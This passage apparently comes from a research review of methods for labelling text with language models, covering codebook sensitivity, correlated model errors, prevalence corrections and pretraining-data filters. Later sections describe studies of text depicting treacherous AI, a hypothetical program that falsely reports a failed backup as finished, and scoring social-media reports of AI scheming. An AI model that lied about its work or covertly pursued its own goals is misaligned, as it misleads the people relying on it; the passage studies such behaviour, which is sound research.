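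Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, repeated the swap with models of up to 70 billion parameters. They counted how often a model followed the new definition and how often it gave the label that would have been correct before the swap. Mistral-7B followed the new definitions 3% to 13% of the time. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, did better on two of the three tasks but still kept the original label far more often:

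| Task | New definition | Original label | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protest events | 24.5% | 57.0% | 18.5% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 24.5% | 45.0% | 30.5% |
| Party manifestos | 0.0% | 49.5% | 50.5% |

These figures come from 200 documents per task and a single rearrangement of the labels, so they are rough.

Fine-tuning on human labels made two smaller models more accurate under the normal codebook, but when the definitions were swapped, they kept the original labels 5 to 29 percentage points more often than before fine-tuning. They followed the new definitions noticeably more often in only one of six comparisons, by 2 points. A researcher who fine-tunes a model and later revises the codebook may therefore keep getting labels that follow the old version.

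Worked examples had much more influence. In one experiment, Mishra and colleagues swapped two categories in the violence codebook and put similar labelled reports in the prompt. Mistral-7B's F1 under the new definitions was 0.37 when these examples kept their old labels and 0.74 when they were relabelled to match. Anyone who revises a codebook should therefore revise its examples too.

*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) reports that performance drops a lot when definitions are swapped or corrupted, and concludes that models rely heavily on them. This is compatible with the results of Mishra and colleagues, because a swapped definition can pull a model away from the original label without leading it to the new one. That would explain why so many labels in the table match neither. In He and colleagues' study, models given short definitions performed only slightly worse with generic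 labels. Their scores with swapped labels were very low (an F1 of 0.06 to 0.19), but He and colleagues warn that the prompts still contained some of the original names, which may have confused the models.

The swap is also a strange request, because no researcher would call a riot an assassination. A model might reasonably treat the mismatch as a mistake. People might struggle with it too, but He and colleagues did not test any people.

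### Competing definitions from real codebooks

A more realistic test is to switch between definitions that researchers use. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, did this for six concepts with three newer models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5). Each model labelled the same texts under four or five competing definitions of each concept and, as a control, under paraphrases that kept the rule the same. The table gives the average share of labels that changed, with the range across the three models.

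| Concept | Different definition | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | 40–47% | 6–12% |
| Assassination | 40–54% | 12–15% |
| Terrorism | 22–41% | 11–14% |
| Hate speech | 3–5% | 1–2% |
| Climate contrarianism | 20–30% | 8–12% |
| Fake news | 14–61% | 5–22% |

The labels also changed in the right direction. In 2024 a consortium that counts American protests stopped counting labour strikes. When Mamaev and colleagues switched from the 2021 definition to the 2024 one, Gemma changed 264 texts from "include" to "exclude" and only 10 the other way. Claude changed 309 to "exclude" and 14 to "include". All three models cited the new exclusion when labelling a report of nurses picketing a hospital.

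This is good evidence that newer models use the definitions they receive. But the clearest examples involve rules about facts stated in the text, such as whether at least 50 people attended or whether the victim died. A definition that separates withholding a fact from deceiving someone requires more inference, and the models may not follow it as well.

The newer models still make some errors. Two definitions of assassination differed only in that the stricter one required the attack to succeed, so every text that met the stricter definition also met the looser one. Yet of the texts that a model included under the stricter definition, it left out 5% to 10% under the looser one. Random variation explains part of this for Claude, which changed 12% of its labels in a small sample of assassination texts when given the same prompt again. None of the swap tests above used a frontier model from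 2026, so they don't show whether the best current models would still fail them.

Claude's high figures for fake news came instead from labelling texts in batches. Mamaev and colleagues sent it up to 50 texts at a time, and it tended to give every text in a batch the same label. When they resent one batch with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed. Labelling texts one at a time avoids this problem.

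The models flagged at most 3.3% of the texts as hate speech under any definition, so few labels could change. The low figures for hate speech therefore don't show that its definition hardly matters. If a model flags 3% of texts under each of two definitions and its labels differ on 3% of all texts, it has flagged only 1.5% of texts both times. Two thirds of the texts it flagged at least once were then flagged under only one definition. For a rare label, the share of flagged texts whose label changes is therefore more informative than the share of all texts.

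### Errors that definitions do not correct

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested whether better instructions correct a model's first answer. Nine models labelled posts for toxicity or hate speech given only the category name, then again given definitions, examples or both. The extra information corrected 35% of their errors, but only 21% of those where the model had reported more than 90% confidence. In a smaller test on irony and subjectivity, examples corrected 45% of errors.

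These figures probably understate how well the models use instructions, because some apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. Casanova and colleagues also tested older models than Mamaev and colleagues did. When Casanova and colleagues gave models a definition from the wrong dataset, the models flagged too few posts if the definition was narrow and too many if it was broad, but their average confidence stayed between 85% and 91%. A high confidence score therefore doesn't show that a model has the right definition.

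### Social-desirability bias

People sometimes give the answer that sounds acceptable instead of the accurate one, which survey researchers call social-desirability bias. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, looked for something similar in three 7-billion-parameter models: Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They labelled tweets for hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. The models made very different errors on the two tasks with a harmful label:

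| Task | Model | Harmful tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 73% | 3% |
| | Mistral | 31% | 17% |
| | Qwen2.5 | 26% | 18% |
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 32% | 24% |
| | Mistral | 5% | 60% |
| | Qwen2.5 | 7% | 53% |

Zephyr misclassified more than a quarter of the tweets about hate speech, but its errors cancelled out, so its estimate that 43% were hateful matched the reference labels. On abortion, all three models labelled too many tweets as taking no position and underestimated the share against abortion. That share was 67.5% in the reference labels, 28% in Zephyr's labels and 44% in those of the other two models.

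Kotte tried three changes to the prompt. One stressed safety and fairness, another told the model it was a labelling function, and the third allowed it to reason before answering. None helped consistently. The safety prompt lowered Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion from 44% to 37%. Allowing reasoning raised Mistral's estimate from 44% to 54% but lowered Qwen's from 44% to 41%.

The models did make these errors, but the evidence that social desirability bias caused them is weak. Kotte counts both labelling too few tweets as offensive and labelling too many as hateful as forms of the bias, so errors in either direction would fit. The models may have used a different threshold from the people who labelled the tweets. On abortion, a model would answer that a tweet takes no position if it missed an implied one, as well as if it were biased against giving controversial answers. Testing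 the models on equally indirect tweets about an uncontroversial topic would help to separate these two explanations.

These models are much weaker than current ones, so their error rates are weak evidence of what a researcher would get today. But the study shows why researchers should report missed cases and false alarms separately, and check both again after changing models.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

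Reviewing the texts on which models disagree, as Nakamura and colleagues recommend, catches most errors only if the models make unrelated mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this assumption with more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

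Some of this overlap may arise because one wrong option is more plausible than the others. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will both appear to make the same error. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to coding text. The models' departures from the human ratings were strongly correlated, but an odd human rating would again make several models look wrong together.

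*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even stronger correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. However, forecasters all miss the same surprises, and the people were not answering the same questions, so the real gap may be smaller. Neither study tested coding with a codebook, but together they make it unsafe to assume that models' errors are independent.

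Suppose three models label the same 100 stories for whether an AI deceives someone, and each gets 90 right. In one case, their errors are independent. In the other, all three miss the same eight stories, in which an AI tells a kind lie that the codebook counts as deception, and each model makes two more errors of its own.

| | Independent errors | Eight shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Two given models agree | 82% | 96% |
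| All three models agree | 73% | 94% |
| Unanimous labels that are wrong | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| Majority labels that are wrong | 2.8% | 8% |

The models in the second case agree more, but their agreement is weaker evidence that their labels are correct. A researcher who reviewed only the disagreements would read six stories and miss the kind lies. To find them, the researcher would have to check a sample of the documents on which all the models agree.

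Models can also share errors because they share a codebook. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, propose reading five to ten documents for each recurring error and deciding whether the model broke a clear rule, the reference label is wrong, the codebook is unclear, or the concept itself needs a new decision. They rewrite the codebook only when it is unclear. In their two applications, Llama and Gemma both made errors on some of the same categories, and some rewritten rules improved labelling by both models, while others improved it for only one. Nakamura and colleagues' rewritten codebook raised agreement for most of the recent models they tested. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) argues that if a definition is incomplete, a better model will make the labels less noisy but leave them just as biased.

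### Biases in human coders

People also bring their own assumptions to a text. Kotte cites research by Maarten Sap and colleagues showing that coders' identities and beliefs affect how they label harmful language. Kotte also cites a later comparison that found models' biases on hate speech differ in structure from people's. People can also interpret written definitions differently. Tai and Li describe a codebook for how politicians claim credit after European summits. The original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but independent coders using the published codebook reached only about 0.43. The original team had probably agreed on conventions that it never wrote down.

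People and models can be wrong in the same way. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study by Sandra Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT and human raters judged from transcripts how attracted speed-daters were to each other. ChatGPT's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both treated negative words as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction.

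A single model applies its biases to every document it labels, while the biases of several people partly cancel out or show up as disagreement. But a model's bias is easier to measure, because a researcher can have it label thousands of altered texts, which would tire human coders.

### Text about AI

None of the studies discussed here tests whether a model labels text about AI differently from the same text about a person or a company. A study by Julian Ashwin and colleagues, described by Pita, gives some reason to worry that it might. Four models coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, and for ten of the 19 codes, the models' errors depended on characteristics of the people interviewed. A conventional classifier trained on human labels had this problem with only one code, so the difficulty of the task is unlikely to explain this pattern.

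With depictions of AI, the bias could lead a model to label characters as deceptive too often or too rarely. It may apply the label too often if it has learned from many stories about treacherous machines, or too rarely if it has learned to describe AI systems as having no intentions.

A swap experiment could measure this. Researchers would write several hundred short passages, each in three versions that differ only in who acts. In one passage, for example, a scheduling program tells a manager that a backup has finished, although its own log shows that the backup failed. In the other two versions, the actor is a technician or a contracting firm. The codebook would refer to "the actor" throughout, and the model would label each version in a separate conversation.

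The comparison needs two controls. The first is to run the same passage twice. The second is to replace one technician with another, or one program with another, and count how many labels change when only a name changes. These controls play the same role as the paraphrases in Mamaev and colleagues' study.

Suppose a model labels AI and technician versions of 400 passages, and finds deception only in the AI version for 30 passages and only in the technician version for 10. That means it flags AI systems 5 percentage points more often for the same conduct. If the actor made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time. Running the test separately for deception, power-seeking and self-preservation could show whether the bias differs between them. Researchers could also include versions that name the model doing the labelling. Kim and colleagues found that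 models used as judges overrated other models from the same company, apparently because they made the same mistakes.

Fair passages will be easiest to write for deception, because a false statement is much the same whoever makes it. Other behaviours are harder, since a program that copies itself to another server has no close human equivalent, and a company that tries to gain market share is doing what companies normally do. People should therefore label the passages too, using the same codebook. If they also flag the AI versions more often, the passages may not be equivalent, or the people may have learned from the same stories as the model.

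## From labelling errors to estimates for a whole corpus

A model that labels a few hundred test documents well can still badly misestimate how common a label is in a corpus of millions. Test sets usually contain a far higher share of true cases than the corpus does, so when a label is rare in the corpus, an error rate that looked negligible in the test set can produce more false positives than there are true cases.

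### A rare label in a large corpus

Suppose a model labels documents for whether they show an AI system deceiving someone. It finds 90% of the true cases (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the others (a specificity of 99%). On a test set of 100 true cases and 100 others, it would flag 91 documents, 90 of them correctly, and its kappa would be 0.89.

Now suppose the model labels a million documents, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are true cases. It finds 900 of them but also wrongly flags 9,990 of the other 999,000. The table shows how much the result depends on specificity.

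| Specificity | True cases flagged | Other documents flagged | Share flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 900 | 9,990 | 1.09% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 900 | 999 | 0.19% | 47% |
| 99.99% | 900 | 100 | 0.10% | 90% |

In the first row, the flagged share is about eleven times the true share, so a researcher who studied the flagged documents would mostly be studying the model's mistakes. If the model tends to misread news about computer security, for example, the researcher might conclude that such news often depicts AI systems as deceptive.

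A small test set can't show which row applies. A model that makes no errors on 100 non-cases could still have a specificity of 97%.

How much this matters depends on what the labels are for. A team removing deceptive AI characters from training data may not mind losing 1% of its other documents, but the same errors would make an estimate of how common these characters are wrong by a factor of eleven.

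### Recovering the true share

If the error rates are known, the true share can be worked out from the flagged share. Let $\theta$ be the true share, $p$ the flagged share, $r$ the recall and $s$ the specificity. The flagged documents are the true cases that the model finds plus the others that it wrongly flags:

$$p = r\theta + (1 - s)(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + s - 1}{r + s - 1}$$

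Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it for imperfect screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models that grade other models' answers. In the example, it turns a flagged share of 1.089% back into 0.1%, but only if the specificity is almost exactly right:

| Assumed specificity | Estimated true share |
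|---|---|
| 98.9% | −0.01% |
| 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 99.1% | 0.21% |
| 99.5% | 0.66% |
| 99.9% | 1.10% |

If specificity is off by a tenth of a percentage point, the estimate doubles or becomes negative. Recall matters much less, since lowering it from 90% to 80% would raise the estimate only to 0.11%.

To measure specificity well enough to estimate the share to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to label about 190,000 documents. They could estimate the share just as accurately without a model by labelling about 15,000 random documents. Even with a specificity of 99.9%, the correction would need roughly 20,000 labels. Lee and colleagues derive a general condition for when the corrected estimate beats human labels alone. The condition is easiest to meet when the true share is near one half. None of the seven models they tested on one set of human preferences met it.

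Published corrections have run into this problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model to check whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For a set of films, the study estimated specificity from only three labels, and three of the four corrected shares came out below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) avoids negative values by setting the estimate to zero if the model flags fewer than 3.2% of items, but that cutoff is based on only three errors on 94 items.

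The correction also assumes that the model's error rates are the same in the corpus as in the sample used to measure them. Lee and colleagues show that the sample can contain a different share of true cases from the corpus, so researchers can add extra ones. But its documents must not be easier or harder to label than those in the corpus. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used models to grade two other models' answers to biology questions, and the graders were much less reliable on one model's answers. Applying a single set of error rates to both models produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better.

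The same could happen with a comparison of news and fiction. Suppose that 0.1% of the documents in each are true cases, but specificity is 99.5% for news and 98.5% for fiction. The model will flag about 0.6% of the news and 1.6% of the fiction. Correcting both with the average specificity of 99% gives estimates of −0.5% for news and 0.7% for fiction.

### LLM hacking

Social scientists usually want to compare groups, for example to find out whether British Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such comparisons go wrong when a model does the labelling. It defines LLM hacking as reaching a wrong conclusion, deliberately or not, because of the choice of model, prompt or settings.

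They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, including stance, framing and ideology, and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups. Eighteen models labelled the texts, with five to seven prompts per task. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression on the human labels and one on each set of model labels, then checked whether the model labels led to the same conclusion about statistical significance as the human labels.

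| Labels from | Found a difference that human labels did not | Missed a difference | Reversed a difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labelling | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. It ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for ideology and framing with some models.

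The choice of model and prompt could often change the conclusion. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination reversed it for 68% of the hypotheses. With 90 or more combinations per task, some were bound to give a wrong result. But even the seven best models could produce a false difference for 70% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers choose their models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them.

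The 26% in the first column is the most worrying figure, because a sound test should find a false difference only about 5% of the time. False differences will be more common if the model makes different errors on different groups, as in the example of news and fiction. More text makes this worse, because the confidence interval shrinks as the corpus grows but the bias doesn't. In a corpus of billions of pages, even a tiny bias will look highly statistically significant. Accurate labels can also lead to wrong conclusions. On one task, labels with an F1 of 96% did so 16% of the time.

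These figures somewhat overstate the problem. A change in p-value from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a wrong conclusion, and errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold, although they remained frequent far from it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the team limited their answers to 20 tokens (short pieces of text), which left no room for reasoning. Current models would probably do better.

Baumann and colleagues also report that the risk was unrelated to how well human coders agreed. This is weak evidence, because they had already removed the texts on which coders disagreed, and measured agreement was perfect on many of the remaining tasks.

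### Correcting estimates with a random sample

Researchers can avoid estimating specificity separately by having people label a random sample of the corpus itself. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use such a sample to measure how far the model's labels are off on average, then subtract that error from the model's result for the whole corpus:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_j) - Y_j\bigr)$$

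The first term is the share that the model flags among $N$ documents without human labels. The second, called the rectifier, is the average difference between the model's label $f(X_j)$ and the human label $Y_j$ in a sample of $n$ documents.

Suppose that a model flags 12% of a million documents. People then label a random 1,000. The model has wrongly flagged 40 of these and missed 10, so its share is 3 percentage points too high, and the corrected estimate is 9%. If people flagged 95 of the 1,000, the human labels alone would give 9.5%. The 95% confidence interval is about ±1.4 points for the corrected estimate and ±1.8 for the estimate from human labels alone.

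The method gives valid estimates however bad the model is, but they can be less precise than estimates from human labels alone. In the example with a prevalence of 0.1% and a specificity of 99%, the method would need about ten times as many human labels for the same precision, because most of the variation comes from the model's false flags. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing how much weight to give the model. With the best weight, using the model would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 7%, or by about 43% if the specificity were 99.9%.

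Design-based supervised learning applies a similar correction to each document, so that researchers can use the results in a regression. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, set out the procedure:

1. Choose documents at random for experts to label, and record each document's probability $\pi$ of being chosen.
2. Train a statistical model on the expert-labelled documents to predict the expert's label from the language model's label and any other useful information. To avoid overfitting, divide the documents into groups and predict each group's labels with a model trained on the others.
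3. Give every document a corrected value. If an expert hasn't read it, this is just the prediction $\hat g$. If an expert has labelled it $Y$, the corrected value is $\hat g + (Y - \hat g)/\pi$.
4. Run the regression on the corrected values.

Suppose experts read one document in 100, and an expert labels one of these 1 where the model predicted 0.2. Its corrected value is 0.2 + 0.8/0.01 = 80.2. This makes no sense as a label, but the document stands in for about 99 similar ones that no expert read, and the average over the corpus comes out right.

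Egami and colleagues show that even accurate labels need correction. In one simulation, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested the correction on datasets from Ziems and colleagues' benchmark, with 100 expert labels for each. For misinformation, the language model was 78% accurate and its raw estimate of prevalence was off by 9 percentage points. The correction removed this bias and left a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 using the expert labels alone. Adding the model's labels therefore reduced the error about as much as adding 35 expert labels would have. For toxicity, where the model was only 57% accurate, the gain was equivalent to about four more expert labels.

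The method also lets experts read a larger share of some kinds of document than others, which helps with rare labels. In the corpus of a million documents, experts could read 1,000 of the 10,890 that the model flagged. They would find about 83 true cases, which gives an estimate of 900 for all the flagged documents, give or take about 190. The cases that the model missed are much harder to count, because only about one in 10,000 unflagged documents is a true case. If the experts read 4,000 unflagged documents, they would probably find none, but there could still be more than 700 missed cases in the corpus.

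Unflagged documents can't be skipped altogether, because the method can correct for missed cases only if every document has some chance of being chosen.

Baumann and colleagues tested several of these corrections. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones and leaving the rest uncorrected still produced false differences 30% to 38% of the time. Design-based supervised learning greatly reduced this rate. A related method, confidence-driven inference, which has people label more of the texts that the model probably got wrong, reduced it to about 5% with 100 human labels. But the corrected estimates missed real differences much more often than the uncorrected ones, by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels and no model had the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

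That result probably makes human labels look slightly better than they are, because the full set of human labels in each dataset served as the reference, and the sample of 1,000 could make up as much as 70% of that set. Still, the result fits with Egami and colleagues' finding that model labels add little unless they are accurate. A researcher who can afford only a few hundred human labels should not expect model labels to make up for the shortage.

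Both methods treat the human labels as correct, so they estimate the share that the human coders would have found if they had read every document. For a rare label, even careful coders may not be accurate enough. If they miss 10% of true cases and wrongly flag one in 500 other documents, they will estimate a true share of 0.1% as about 0.29%, and neither method will correct the error.

### Texts with no single right label

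For texts that stay ambiguous under a good codebook, Nakamura and colleagues calculate their range of estimates with what they call ambiguity-aware bounds. Let $c$ be the share of all texts that are clear and labelled "yes", and let $a$ be the share that are ambiguous. The true share $\theta$ then lies in the range

$$c \le \theta \le c + a$$

The lower end of the range counts every ambiguous text as "no", and the upper end counts every one as "yes". If 10% of texts are a clear "yes" and 8% are ambiguous, the range is 10% to 18%.

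People can't check a whole corpus for ambiguity, so they review a random sample and mark the texts for which the codebook allows more than one label. Several models then label every text, and their disagreement roughly indicates which of the other texts are ambiguous. The researcher uses the random sample to correct for errors in this indicator, as in design-based supervised learning.

The method allows for texts that have no correct label, but it assumes that people can tell which texts are ambiguous. Nakamura and colleagues advise reviewers to mark a text as ambiguous when in doubt, because missing ambiguous texts makes the range too narrow, while marking too many only makes it wider. The simple version also assumes that the models label clear texts correctly. A fuller version uses the reviewers' labels to correct the models' errors on those texts.

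Nakamura and colleagues applied the bounds to the UN speeches on climate security. They reviewed 200 of the 4,525 speech segments and judged 24 ambiguous. Design-based supervised learning gave fairly precise estimates of how much more or less often particular groups of states used security language. The bounds were much wider, and some ways of labelling the ambiguous segments reversed the direction of the estimated effect.

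The bounds describe the worst case, which is much more extreme than what is likely. To get the lowest estimate for a group of states, the method labels ambiguous segments in whatever way lowers that estimate, generally "no" for that group and "yes" for others. A coder who settled on one reading of the codebook would be unlikely to produce that pattern. Writing out two or three reasonable versions of the codebook and running the analysis under each would be more informative.

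For a rare label, ambiguity can easily matter more than the model's errors. If 0.1% of documents clearly show an AI system deceiving someone and another 0.3% arguably do, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.4%, a fourfold difference. Collecting more labels won't narrow that range unless the researcher also decides what counts as deception.

### Training a small classifier on a large model's labels

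Running a large model on billions of pages is usually too expensive, so a team can have it label a sample and then train a much smaller classifier to reproduce the labels. The classifier scores every page in the corpus, and the team flags pages that score above a chosen threshold.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic built to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. Among the several classifiers the team compared, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules, had an F1 of 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples had 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used the small model.

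A model trained on the filtered data answered 30.8% of questions about hazardous knowledge correctly, compared with 33.7% for one trained on unfiltered data. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut the model's advantage over guessing by about a third. Filtering did not significantly reduce performance on harmless tasks.

The F1 scores are weaker evidence that the classifiers worked on real web pages, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the test documents. The prompted Claude scored highest in the test, but when the team combined it with the small classifier in a two-step filter, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that the real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones.

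An F1 of 0.94 is also weak evidence about precision on the web. If half of the test documents were harmful and the classifier made both kinds of error equally often, its specificity would be 94%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, only about 1.5% of its flags would be correct. The real figure was probably higher, because the harmless test documents were answers to chemistry and biology questions, which are easier to confuse with weapons information than a typical web page is. The team could also raise the threshold to increase precision. They checked some flagged documents by hand and found that these did contain the kind of information they wanted to remove, which is good evidence about precision but doesn't show how much the filter missed.

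When a small classifier learns from a large model's labels, the type of error matters more than the number. If the large model mislabels a random 5% of the training documents, the mistakes have no pattern to learn, and the small classifier may largely ignore them. But if the large model never labels lies told out of kindness as deception, the small classifier will learn the same rule. Testing the small classifier against the large model's labels won't reveal the cases the large model missed. If the large model finds 90% of true cases, and the small classifier finds 90% of those and none of the rest, the small classifier's recall is 81%, but the test will show 90%.

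The choice of training documents can make this worse. With a specificity of 99% and a prevalence of 0.1%, 92% of the documents that the large model flags in a random sample will be false positives, so the small classifier would learn mainly from the large model's mistakes. If the team finds enough extra candidates to raise the share of true cases to 10%, about 91% of the flags will be correct. However, finding these candidates with a keyword search may teach the classifier to miss stories that don't use the keywords.

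A team can also have the large model check everything the small classifier flags. Suppose each has a specificity of 99% and keeps 90% of the true cases it reads. If their errors were independent, precision would rise from 8% to about 89%. But the small classifier learned from the large model, so they will tend to mislabel the same documents. If the large model accepts a fifth of the small classifier's false positives, precision will be only about 29%.

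## Existing attempts to label how documents portray AI

Researchers have already filtered a training corpus by how its documents portray AI, using keywords instead of a language model. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model on text about treacherous AI makes it more likely to behave treacherously. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only what the training text contained about AI. They first had to find text about AI treachery among 500 billion tokens of web pages.

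### A keyword filter built for recall

The team wrote a blocklist of 685 terms in nine categories. A single term from any of four categories is enough to flag a document. These categories cover fictional villains such as HAL 9000 and Skynet, AI safety organisations, AI companies, and general vocabulary such as "LLM" and "transformer". The other five categories are a list of words for an intelligent entity, such as "ai" or "robot", and four lists of negative words, such as "kills", "deceives", "evil" or "extinction". The filter flags a document if an entity word and a negative word both appear anywhere in it.

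To design the list, the team labelled 529 documents. Some had nothing to do with AI, some discussed it neutrally, and a few described well-behaved AI. The team put 230 in a broad group that covers both misaligned AI and other intelligent non-humans in conflict with people. They wanted to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data. The final list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training.

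Catching all 230 documents would not show that the filter has high recall on the web, because the team designed the keyword list to catch them. The sample also suits a keyword filter. It came mainly from LessWrong (an online forum with a lot of discussion of AI risk), a collection of AI safety literature, and web pages that the team found by searching for science-fiction terms. A keyword list is likely to miss a story that refers to its AI only by a first name, and such a sample is unlikely to include one.

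Tice and colleagues don't report how often coders agreed or how many people labelled each document. Another coder might have defined the group of documents differently, for example by leaving out news reports in which an expert warns about AI. They also don't report how many of the other 299 documents the list flagged, which would have given a rough idea of its specificity.

### What the filter caught

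The team deliberately gave up precision for recall, and they say the filter is probably unsuitable for production use. For example, "goals" is on one of the negative lists, so a football report that mentions an AI system for tracking players could meet the rule. The word "transformer" alone could flag an article about electrical equipment, unless the team's actual search patterns are narrower than the printed examples. The most common triggers were technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks", so much of the removed text was probably ordinary technical writing.

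The paper prints three flagged documents:

- A news report about a university event on the military use of AI describes a robot that finds land mines and quotes speakers on ethics.
- An essay on ethical development calls badly applied AI "a dangerous snake oil". Its complaint is about how people use AI.
- In a podcast transcript, the host promotes a free course on networking, and then a speaker imagines humans in "genocidal conflict" with another intelligent, human-like species. The caption describes this as conflict between humans and AIs, but the printed passage doesn't mention AI.

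None of the three documents shows an AI system deceiving anyone, seeking power or protecting itself, so all three flags would be wrong as depiction labels. They are easier to defend given the team's aims. The team wanted to remove most text about AI, and the first two documents are about AI. The podcast arguably fits the broad group, which includes conflict with any intelligent non-human.

GPT-5.1 also selected these three documents for removal in a separate analysis. A more capable coder therefore doesn't help much if the category is too broad for the purpose. If 0.1% of the corpus contained the relevant depictions, at most about 1% of what the filter flagged would contain them.

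### Would finer labels have helped?

The team tested the trained models on short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option, so random guessing would choose the misaligned option 50% of the time. On the main set of questions, the model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and the model trained on filtered text did so 31% of the time. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI to the unfiltered text reduced the rate to 9%. These documents made up about 1% of the total.

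Those documents described scenarios like those in the questions, which could have exaggerated their effect. But the results were similar on a second set of questions for which the team had written no documents. There, filtering reduced the rate from 40% to 22%, and adding documents reduced it to 6%.

Even a crude filter had a clear effect, but the experiment doesn't show which of the removed documents mattered, because the filter removed neutral and favourable text about AI as well as depictions of villainous AI. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI, instead of filtering, raised the rate only from 45% to 51% on the main questions and didn't change it on the second set. This is some evidence that depictions of misaligned AI don't explain the whole effect of filtering, but the web may already contain enough of them that adding more makes little difference.

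With finer labels, researchers could remove only the depictions of misaligned AI from one model's training data, remove an equal amount of other text about AI from another's, and compare the two models. Tice and colleagues didn't make this comparison, so the gain from finer labels is unmeasured.

For a developer who only wants a better-behaved model, these results favour writing new documents, which doesn't require labelling the corpus. Filtering the corpus as well brought only marginal gains, which largely disappeared after post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. Depiction labels are therefore easier to justify for research on why training text affects behaviour than for filtering.

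### Scoring reports of scheming

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, tested something closer to a depiction label. They searched the social network X for posts that shared a conversation in which an AI system seemed to be scheming, defined as covertly pursuing misaligned goals. Coders score each post from 0 (irrelevant) to 9 (unambiguous evidence of serious scheming). The instructions for models list common false positives, such as ordinary mistakes and refusals the developer intended, and make mundane error the default when the model is in doubt. This default is useful because a reader often can't tell whether an agent that deleted someone's files was pursuing its own aim or had misunderstood the request.

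Two experts scored 52 posts and reached a weighted kappa of 0.70, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Nine models then scored the same posts. Their agreement with the experts' consensus ranged from below 0.41 to 0.77 (Claude Opus 4.6).

Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe the 0.77 as exceeding the agreement between the two people, but the comparison favours the model. The consensus was usually the average of the two experts' scores, which is steadier than either expert alone. If two experts agree at $\kappa$, and a third equally reliable expert uses the scale in the same way, the third should agree with their average at about

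$$\frac{4\kappa}{3 + \kappa} = \frac{4 \times 0.70}{3 + 0.70} \approx 0.76$$

Claude therefore did about as well as another expert would have. The true figure may be slightly lower, because the team chose the best of nine models using the same 52 posts.

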